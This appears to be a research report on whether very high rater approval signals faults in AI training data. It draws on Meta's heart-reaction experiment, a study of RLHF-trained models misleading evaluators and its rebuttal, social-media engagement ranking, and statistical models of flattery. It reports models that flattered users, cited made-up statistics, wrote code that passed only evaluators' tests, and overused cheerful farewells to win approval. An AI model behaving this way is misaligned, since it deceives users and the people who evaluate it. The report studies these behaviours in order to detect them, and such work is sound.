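| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
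| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts were so rare, the 28% rise amounts to about 280 more hearts per million responses. The moderate version received about 97 more per million, and the 95% confidence interval for its percentage increase ran from under 1% to nearly 19%.

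Helpfulness fell moderately. Han and colleagues describe the loss as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward-model score mean little because only differences between scores matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.25 points predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. This prediction relies on the helpfulness reward model's score, which does not measure whether the advice was correct. Both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules slightly more often than the baseline. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may come from a greater willingness to answer any request.

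The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, presumably because people give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. The aggressive version started to overuse closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

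Han and colleagues found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety. Helpfulness still fell, which they attribute to a limited optimization budget, where more weight on hearts leaves less for everything else. The design of the training probably contributed to the farewells as well. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so nothing directly penalized an unhelpful goodbye on the prompts meant to win hearts. As a related fix, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

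Han and colleagues also tried cleaning the data. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, so the reward model had learned to score refusals lower. They used a simple safety classifier to filter out examples that contributed to this bias, but it shrank only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. They do not explain the weak result. The bias probably comes mostly from good refusals that got no heart, and removing some bad responses that did get one does not change how those refusals are labeled. An audit of highly approved responses would also miss these refusals, because it never examines good responses that users failed to reward.

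### What a flag on hearts would have caught

Reading individual responses with hearts would have revealed little in this case, because a warm goodbye at the end of a conversation is a good response and an auditor should approve it. The problem started when the model learned to say goodbye to someone who had just said hello.

Grouping the data would have worked better, because messages with "bye" got twice as many hearts as other messages without being twice as useful. But someone would have had to think of grouping by farewells. If farewells were as common in the training data as in the baseline's responses, an auditor could easily have missed the pattern, because 1,000 messages with hearts would have contained about 14 farewells, compared with 7 in a random sample.

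A flag would have fired most clearly on the comparison between whole models. A 28% gain in hearts stands out, and an auditor comparing the two versions' transcripts would have seen the farewells and the missing questions within minutes. Han and colleagues made this kind of comparison themselves and judged that the moderate version struck the better balance. Its 9.7% gain might not have triggered a flag, although its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled.

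Removing the farewells would also have left most of the extra approval unexplained. If the added farewells still earned hearts at twice the average rate, they account for about 2 points of the 28% gain. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone, and an auditor would find it much harder to decide whether that was an improvement. Some users value encouragement for its own sake, as the complaints about colder models later that year showed. Accuracy is a clearer concern, because the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones and could have scored a cheerful response just as highly when it was wrong.

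### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

A heart reflects both how much a rater enjoyed an answer and how good they judged it to be. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked people only whether an answer was correct, and paid them more when they judged correctly. Even so, the study reported that training the models made the evaluators easier to fool.

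The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the arguments, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

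For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models, one that predicted votes from Chatbot Arena and one that predicted people's judgments on this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot had usually written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
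|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

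Wen and colleagues also looked at how wrong outputs convinced evaluators. Before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent, and some cited made-up statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but every test its evaluator wrote. The version from before training had passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

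### What the re-examination found

The study presented this as the result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning it. After training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

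The cause was in the training code, which cut the passages off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though they averaged about 5,000. For most questions, the text that was left did not contain the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

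Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell well below 70%, though it did not decline during training as it had in their rerun of the original. The missing text therefore had a large effect, but it may not explain all of the original result.

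The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The second point is partly persuasive, because raters often do judge answers they cannot check. But the paper had not described either choice. It had also contrasted its own "standard, innocuous practices" with the artificial setups of earlier work, although making a model argue about a text it has never seen is artificial too.

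The human results are still valid as measurements. Evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers from this particular trained model, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Their criticism also weakens the programming result less. Training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They have not tested this, or the reading task with the task-specific reward.

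The experiment still shows that training can reward persuasion when the reward depends on a judge who lacks the information to check the answer, but it no longer shows that standard RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that optimizing for users' feedback has had this effect in real products. Carroll has also studied this danger with simulated users.

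Approval rose by 6 to 14 points in all three versions of the experiment, enough to trigger a flag on high approval for the model as a whole. A developer without the correct answers would have taken the rise for progress, although an auditor's check against those answers would have shown that correctness had hardly changed.

For single responses, the value of the flag depends on the reward used in training. When the reward was based on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators were wrong 48% of the time. Since about half of the answers were wrong, an auditor who checked only approved answers would have found errors about as often as one who checked at random. When the reward was based on the task-specific judgments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by reversing every verdict. Approval was a warning sign only in this second case, where the reward model did not see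 the passage.

Either way, the audit would have needed more than a second opinion. The evaluators were experienced and well motivated, and another person with the same three minutes would probably have made the same mistakes. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and each coding problem had an average of about 34 tests. An auditor with those resources could search the passage to check whether a quotation was invented, or run inputs the evaluators had not thought of.

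## What recommender systems learned from optimising engagement

Social media companies faced the gap between approval and quality years before AI developers did. Their recommender systems, which choose the posts each person sees, learn from clicks, likes, replies and watch time, which platforms call engagement. These signals are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but people click on things they regret and reply to things they dislike. Researchers have measured how far engagement differs from what people say they want, and platforms have tried several ways of treating popular posts with suspicion.

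### How an engagement score ranks a feed

A platform wants its users to keep coming back, but that goal doesn't tell it which post to show next. Twitter (now X) has about 400 million new posts a day and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review. The system therefore predicts how a user would react to each candidate post and adds up the predictions:

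score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(click) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the platform sets. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by platform staff and academics.

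An engagement formula can rank posts highly that users don't want to see, because it counts a reaction regardless of the reason for it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) notes that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.127. An insulting political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.29, so it appears first, even if the user would reply only to complain. If the user does reply, the system learns from that reply and shows them more posts of the same kind.

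People also react before they have had time to think. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook found each user has a "behavioral" self, who clicks and likes, and an "aspirational" self, who asks in surveys for things the user then doesn't click on. Neither is a perfect guide to what the user wants. Someone who asks for more serious news but never reads it may be describing who they would like to be.

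### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two kinds of preference directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

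The newest tweets make a good baseline because they reflect the user's own choice of accounts. If someone follows angry people, both the newest tweets and the algorithm's selection will contain anger, and only the difference between them comes from the ranking. The preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives these differences in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the algorithm's tweets had more of the quality measured.

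| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The effects on what users wanted are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, users would prefer a random political tweet from the newest-first set to one of the algorithm's about 55% of the time. The effect on anger is much larger. By the same calculation, the algorithm's political tweet would be angrier about 70% of the time. The algorithm's choices also contained more hostility between political groups and left readers feeling worse about the other side.

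In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users with a newest-first feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the normal ranking, which suggested that the ranking was a clear success. But when Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets, the ranking algorithm did only slightly better than a newest-first feed, and it did worse on politics. An average over all subjects would have hidden this problem because it was concentrated in one subject, much as the preference for validation in AI responses is strongest in personal disputes.

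Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but they traced most of the drop in hostility to the loss of attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking the same person to think again therefore corrected some faults but left the ones the person liked on reflection. An audit of preference data that only gives the original rater more time has the same weakness.

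The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large election survey.

### Some reactions mislead more than others

Epstein and colleagues studied a longer-lasting kind of preference, people's basic values. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American X users. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or rule-following. The researchers compared these with the values each user claimed to hold, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

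Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. People also tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had a correlation close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

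The likely explanation is that people reply to argue, and the algorithm then shows them more of what they argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causally, and they have data on only 961 individual reactions from 149 people. Their replication also found a slightly positive match between Republicans' values and what the algorithm promoted.

If that is right, part of the problem with feeds does not apply to preference data. A thumbs-up or a vote for a response is much closer to a like than to an angry reply, so it should be a better guide to what people value. It is still imperfect, since training a chatbot on heart reactions at Meta made it less helpful.

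### What happened when platforms used other signals

Cunningham and colleagues drew on published and leaked company documents and on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Two of the experiments they describe ran long enough to show a reversal.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people watched 0.5% less. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing many quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

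Cunningham and colleagues report that tests to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have favoured the worse feed at both YouTube and Facebook. OpenAI admitted to a similar focus on short-term feedback after its GPT-4o update. However, the long-run gains at YouTube and Facebook were in use, and people can use a product more without being better off.

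An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 comes closer to the idea that extreme popularity is a warning sign. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, users rated fewer as good and more as bad than they did on average. The summary doesn't include the size of the difference. The question is also an awkward measure of quality, since people may rate an accurate report of a massacre as bad for the world because the massacre itself was bad.

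In 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the entries on Facebook's public lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links failed basic checks, for example because they came from anonymous accounts or copied other people's material. Without the failure rate for ordinary posts, nobody can tell whether popularity predicted these failures. An audit of preference data that examined only the best-liked responses would have the same problem.

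Removing the popularity signal can also make a feed worse. When researchers gave some Facebook users a newest-first feed in 2020, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. The normal ranking relied on engagement, but it also included quality measures that limited how much users saw from those sources.

Platforms can ask people whether a post was worth their time, but few users answer. Several companies therefore train a model to predict the answers, much as AI developers train a reward model. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. The answers also depend on how the question is worded, and nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Still, adding predicted answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test at Facebook.

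### Penalties for clickbait and borderline posts

Facebook acted early on the gap between what people clicked and what they said they preferred. Clickbait headlines hold back the point of a story so that people have to click to learn it. *News Feed FYI* (2014) reported that people preferred informative headlines 80% of the time when Facebook asked them, although clickbait got plenty of clicks. Facebook's new rule compared clicks with the time people then spent reading. If many people clicked on a link and came straight back, the link would appear lower in the feed. Facebook also checked whether a link with many clicks got unusually few likes and comments.

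The trigger was therefore a mismatch between clicks and reading time, since a link with many clicks and many long reads kept its place. Likes could mislead in the same way as clicks. According to the NZ Herald, Adam Mosseri, then a Facebook executive, described people who like a story, click on it, feel deceived and take back the like.

Software applied the rule, and no person read the article before its ranking fell. Digiday objected that a publisher who delivers the news in a few seconds would look the same as one who disappoints readers. Facebook announced the rule without giving an error rate, so the size of that problem is unknown.

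In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters on a press call that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the platform's rules. He said this seemed to be true wherever the company drew the line (Facebook, 2018). In a note published the same day, which Facebook later sent to Dutch officials (Facebook, 2020), he added that people engaged more with such posts even when they said afterwards that they disliked them.

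Stricter rules would not have solved this, because posts just inside the new line would have become the popular ones. Facebook instead trained AI systems to recognize borderline posts and show them to fewer people, with a bigger reduction the closer a post came to the line. The posts stayed up, and no human had to review them before their reach was reduced. Zuckerberg's note includes a graph of the intended effect but no measured results.

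In the proposal for preference data, high rater approval triggers the extra scrutiny. Facebook worried about borderline posts in general because they were popular, but it reduced a particular post's reach because of its content. A borderline post lost reach even if it was dull, and a post far from the line kept its reach however popular it was.

Both measures are penalties, and penalties also affect posts that deserve their audience. Facebook has a similar rule against engagement bait, posts that ask for likes, comments or shares. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* tested posts that help people stop smoking and found that those with engagement bait reached significantly fewer of the page's followers. A human reviewer could have made an exception for these posts.

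### Reviews triggered by popularity

Some platforms send popular posts to human moderators for review. *Preparing for Election Day* (Rosen, 2020) described such a system at Facebook, and TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes another. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has explained how it orders its queue for human review. Tubefilter (2020) reported that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went further when it launched Spotlight, a feed of short public videos.

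| Review | What triggers it | Before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, viral content review (2020) | A post seems likely to go viral, whatever its subject | The post stays up, and Facebook may reduce its reach |
| Meta, review queue (2024) | Fast sharing moves a post up the queue, as do severity and the likelihood of a violation | Not specified |
| TikTok | A video has a high number of views | The video is already public |
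| Snap, Spotlight (2020) | Someone submits a video, popular or not | The video does not appear |

Facebook's system for reviewing popular posts is the nearest precedent for auditing well-liked responses. Executives explained in Facebook's *October 7 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020) that it ran alongside the normal review, which looked for signs of a violation. It was meant to catch posts that the normal review missed or reached too late. A post's popularity was enough to trigger a review, and moderators then judged the post against the ordinary rules.

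A week later the company used it on a news story about Joe Biden's son. It reduced the story's reach while fact-checkers looked into it, according to Roberts (2020), in *Facebook’s new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*. In a 2024 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook should not have demoted the story. Although the hold was meant to be neutral, it penalised the story before fact-checkers reached a verdict, because news loses much of its value in a few days.

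TikTok's approach has the opposite problem. Andrew Kaung, a former employee, has said that one of its reviews once began only when a video reached 10,000 views, so thousands of people could see a harmful video before a moderator did. Snap avoided both problems when it launched Spotlight by checking every video first, which takes far more labour. Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility* now describes a mixture of software and human review, with stricter standards for posts that Snap recommends widely than for posts that only friends see.

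In their descriptions, none of these companies reports how many violations the reviews found, or whether popular posts broke the rules more often than others. Roberts asked Facebook how often it had used its system and got no figures. Meta's cross-check programme gave extra review to posts by prominent users, but the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the company had not tracked whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate. These precedents show that a large company can run a popularity trigger, but they provide no evidence that the trigger finds more faults than a random sample would.

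Meta has also given up part of the arrangement. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025). Notes written by users replaced the programme.

### What carries over to preference data

Platforms have a good reason to review popular posts even if those posts are no worse than the rest. A false claim does more harm if a million people see it than if a hundred do, so a moderator with time to review one post should choose the more popular one. If a harmful video would eventually reach a million people, a review at 10,000 views can still prevent 99% of the exposure.

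That argument mostly fails for preference data, because a response that wins every vote has no larger audience than one that wins narrowly. Either can do harm later, if training on it makes the assistant write similar responses for everyone. The case for auditing the best-liked responses therefore depends on evidence that they are more often faulty, and the platforms never published such evidence. Rejection sampling is a partial exception, because a fault in a top-scoring draft matters more than a fault in a draft the developer discards.

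A moderator who takes down a post stops people from seeing it, but an auditor who corrects the café response that overlooked the rent may not stop the assistant from learning the same flattery, because it can imitate hundreds of similar responses still in the data. The auditor's finding is more useful if it leads someone to look for those responses.

Facebook's approach to clickbait is a better model for the trigger than virality is. Facebook treated many clicks followed by little reading as suspicious, without having to treat clicks themselves as bad. A developer could likewise look for responses that raters approved of but that did poorly on another signal, such as an automated fact check. Digiday's objection would still apply, because the second signal can also be wrong, but a human auditor could notice the error before the response loses any reward.

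Developers also have time, which Facebook lacked in October 2020. Nobody is waiting to read a training example, so a developer can hold it back while an auditor checks it, train on the rest of the data, and add it to a later round if it proves sound. This is easier for a company that trains on stored data every few months than for one that continually updates its model from live feedback.

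## When a very high score should lower confidence

Probability theory can show what kind of rating error would make a very high score a bad sign, though it can't replace the evidence that the platforms never published. Ordinary random error is only a reason to discount high scores. A very high score is a reason for suspicion when most of the top-scoring responses got there through something other than quality, such as a rare and very effective kind of flattery.

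### Why the top score is usually too high

A response's approval is the sum of its quality and an error:

approval = quality + error

A rating reflects the response's quality plus an error, which covers everything else that affects the rating, such as a tired rater, a lucky phrase or a compliment. Even if the errors average zero, the top-rated response in a group will usually be worse than its rating implies, because a favourable error probably helped it come first.

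Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If their true values lie 1 unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. At 3 units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 at 1 unit apart because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

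Their remedy is to shrink every estimate toward the average, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error follows one with standard deviation σ, then

expected quality = approval / (1 + σ²)

With σ = 1, a response with an approval of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and a response with an approval of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The higher rating overstates quality by more, but the response that received it is still likely to be better. Similarly, in best-of-N selection, the winner of 16 drafts has an average approval of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25, which is still far better than the average of 0 for a random draft.

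A developer who is worried only about random error can apply this discount without auditors by increasing λ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Doubling λ has the same effect on the ideal trained model as halving every reward-model score.

The discount does change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one response scores 3 from a single rater, whose judgment has an error with standard deviation 2, and another scores 2 on the average of 16 such judgments, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.5. Their expected qualities are 0.6 and 1.6, so the response with the lower score is probably better. Collecting more votes would cost less than an audit and would settle which response is better.

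To apply the discount, a developer has to know how much quality and error vary. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates this variation from the whole set of options. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a 2007 article that overlaps with theirs, according to a statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

### How flattery can reverse the ranking

Flattery can make a higher score a sign of lower quality, which random error of the same size for every response never does. Suppose raters judge quality perfectly, except that 2% of responses contain flattery that adds 3 units of approval. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, as before, and flattering responses are no better or worse than the others.

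Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and 2% of responses flatter the user, which adds 3 to their approval. A response can reach an approval of 3 by having a quality of 3, or by having a quality of 0 and flattering the user. Flattery is the likelier explanation, even though few responses flatter, because average quality is so much more common than outstanding quality. The density of the normal distribution is 0.0044 at 3 and 0.399 at 0. Multiplying by the shares of ordinary and flattering responses gives 0.98 × 0.0044 = 0.0043 and 0.02 × 0.399 = 0.0080. About 65% of the responses with an approval of 3 are therefore flattering, and the average quality of all responses with that approval is 0.352 × 3, or about 1.06.

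| Approval | Share that flatter | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.75 |
| 2.5 | 29% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.06 |
| 3.5 | 89% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 97% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2.00 |

Expected quality peaks at an approval score of about 2.2 and falls until about 3.4. Above that, it rises again because nearly every response flatters, so differences in approval reflect only differences in quality.

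The lowest point of the dip, 0.82, is still well above the average response's quality of 0. A response with a very high score deserves less confidence than one with a fairly high score, but it is probably still better than average. Penalizing it so heavily that it ranks below an average response would be a mistake. An audit could instead find the outstanding responses, which make up a third of those with an approval of 3.

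The reversal depends on the size of the boost. Call the boost b, and let p be the share of flattering responses among those with approval a. Then

expected quality = a − b × p

If p stayed the same, one more unit of approval would mean one more unit of quality. But each extra unit of approval also multiplies the odds of flattery by e^b, so p rises at a rate of b × p × (1 − p). The net effect of a small rise in approval is

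change in expected quality = 1 − b² × p × (1 − p)

The product p × (1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the responses flatter. The change can therefore be negative only if b² × 0.25 is more than 1, so b must be more than 2. A boost of 1 or 1.5 makes high scores less impressive, but a higher score is never a worse sign than a lower one.

The share of responses that flatter affects only where the dip occurs. If 0.1% of responses flattered instead of 2%, the dip would be about one unit higher on the scale, where a developer would have few responses to study.

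When ratings also contain random error, the threshold for the boost from flattery becomes 2 standard deviations of approval among ordinary responses. With a boost that large, a flattering response would outscore a randomly chosen ordinary response 92% of the time. In Chatbot Arena, when one response was more agreeable than the other, it won only 59% of votes, which corresponds to a boost of about 0.3 standard deviations.

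Averaging many votes makes a reversal easier because it shrinks the random error but not the boost from flattery. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 unit and each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 2. Flattery would have to add about 4.5 units to reverse the ranking with one rater, but only 2.8 with four. A boost of 3 units would therefore reverse the ranking when four votes were averaged, but not with single votes. Agreement in Chatbot Arena would still be too weak to cause a reversal, since 59% of single votes would imply a boost of only about 0.7 units.

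Raters' ordinary preference for agreement is therefore too weak on its own to make top scores suspicious. This fits the best-of-32 test on Claude, in which the highest-scoring responses were disempowering about as often as random drafts. A rare kind of response that appeals to raters much more strongly could still make a very high score a reason for less confidence, and an average over all agreeable responses would not reveal that effect.

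### When every rater agrees

The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose ten raters compare two responses that are equally likely to be the better one, and each rater independently picks the better response 80% of the time. There is also a 5% chance that the favoured response has some special appeal that gives it a 98% chance of winning each vote, whatever its quality.

| Votes for the favoured response | Chance that it is better |
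|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 94% |
| 7 of 10 | 99.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 99.7% |
| 9 of 10 | 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 78% |

Ten raters who are each right 80% of the time all choose an ordinary better response only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. A response with the special appeal wins all ten votes 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of the time. Weighted by how common each case is, the figures are 0.95 × 0.107 = 0.102 for an ordinary better response, 0.05 × 0.817 = 0.041 for a better response with the appeal, and another 0.041 for a worse response with the appeal. An ordinary worse response almost never wins all ten votes. The chance that a unanimous favourite is the better response is therefore (0.102 + 0.041) / (0.102 + 0.041 + 0.041), or 78%.

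An 8–2 vote nearly rules out an appeal that works on every rater, because it would have won over the two dissenters too. A filter that discards outlying judgments, like the one used for HelpSteer3-Preference, removes this evidence.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out this paradox for police identity parades. In the experiment they used, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a witness would pick a given innocent suspect 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of parades are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If half of suspects are guilty, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

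The idea also appears in ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. The Talmud's reason is that the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. That reason supports an audit, but acquittal is closer to a penalty because it decides the case without the new evidence.

Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper threshold as well as a lower one wherever a hidden failure could produce consistent results. In preference data, a unanimous vote would prompt a check on whether raters were responding to something other than quality.

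The paradox arises only with several raters. With three raters in the example above, a 3–0 vote gives 91% confidence and a 2–1 vote gives 80%, so unanimity is still the better sign. With five, a 5–0 vote gives only 89%, while a 4–1 vote gives 97%. Many preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, so they can't show whether raters agree.

Unanimity is also less suspicious on an easy question, such as a simple sum, than on a hard one, such as whether a business plan is good. If each rater were right 95% of the time, ten votes out of ten would give 94% confidence, because good responses would often win every vote too.

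These percentages depend on the assumed appeal. Gunn and colleagues point out that real biases vary in strength and that the result is sensitive to how they vary. If raters swayed by the appeal could still partly judge quality, enough extra votes would restore confidence. A developer could estimate the figures by auditing some unanimous votes and some split ones.

### How training magnifies faults among top scores

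Training favours the highest scores, so even a few misleading ones among them can matter. Shapira and colleagues worked out how this affects any fault that appears in some of a model's responses.

The ideal solution to the training problem multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight, e^(score/λ). Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the frequency of a fault by

change = covariance of the fault and the weight / average weight

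The covariance is positive when faulty responses have larger weights on average than sound ones. For a fault that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = q × (1 − q) × (W_faulty − W_sound) / W_all

where q is the share of faulty responses before training and each W is an average weight. Suppose 10% of drafts flatter and score 1, the rest score 0, and λ is 0.5. The weights are 7.39 and 1, and the average is 1.64. The formula gives an increase of 35 percentage points, so flattery rises from 10% to 45% of responses.

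The formula uses only the starting model's responses and their scores, so a developer who can recognize the fault in a sample can predict before training whether it will become more common. If the starting model never shows the fault, q is zero and, in this idealized setting, training against the reward can't amplify it.

Because weights grow exponentially with scores, a few very high scores can affect training more than the average score does. Suppose half of a model's responses correct the user and score 1. The other half flatter the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 5. Corrections score higher on average, at 1 compared with 0.5. Training with λ = 5 reduces flattery from 50% to 49% of responses, but training with λ = 1 raises it to 85%.

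Shapira and colleagues give a similar example in which rare, excellent corrections beat a steady preference for agreement. In both cases, comparing average scores can lead to the wrong prediction about which behavior wins when training optimizes hard for the score. In the flattery version, an auditor who read only the top-scoring 5% of responses would find nothing but flattery, which is the best possible case for giving high scores extra scrutiny.

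For best-of-N, the result does not depend on λ or on an ideal solution. Let U be the share of drafts that score no higher than a given draft. Choosing the best of N multiplies that draft's probability by N × U^(N−1), so

change = N × covariance of the fault and U^(N−1)

With N = 16, a draft at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median draft almost disappears. Any fault that is common enough among the very highest scores becomes more common in the output. Applied to the earlier example, in which 2% of responses flatter and gain 3 units of approval, best-of-N gives these results:

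| Drafts | Winners that flatter | Average quality of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.96 |
| 16 | 24% | 1.42 |
| 32 | 40% | 1.44 |
| 64 | 60% | 1.35 |
| 128 | 80% | 1.27 |

Without flattery, the best of 128 drafts would have an average quality of about 2.6. When some drafts flatter, the winner's average quality stops improving after about 32 drafts and then declines, although its score keeps rising. Quality recovers with several hundred drafts, for the same reason that expected quality did at very high approval. The decline happens only if the boost is above 2. With a smaller boost, the winner's average quality would always improve with more drafts, even as winners became more likely to flatter.

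### How often reward models favour agreement with an error

These results do not show whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions where the user typically suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human preferences.

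The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" and similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

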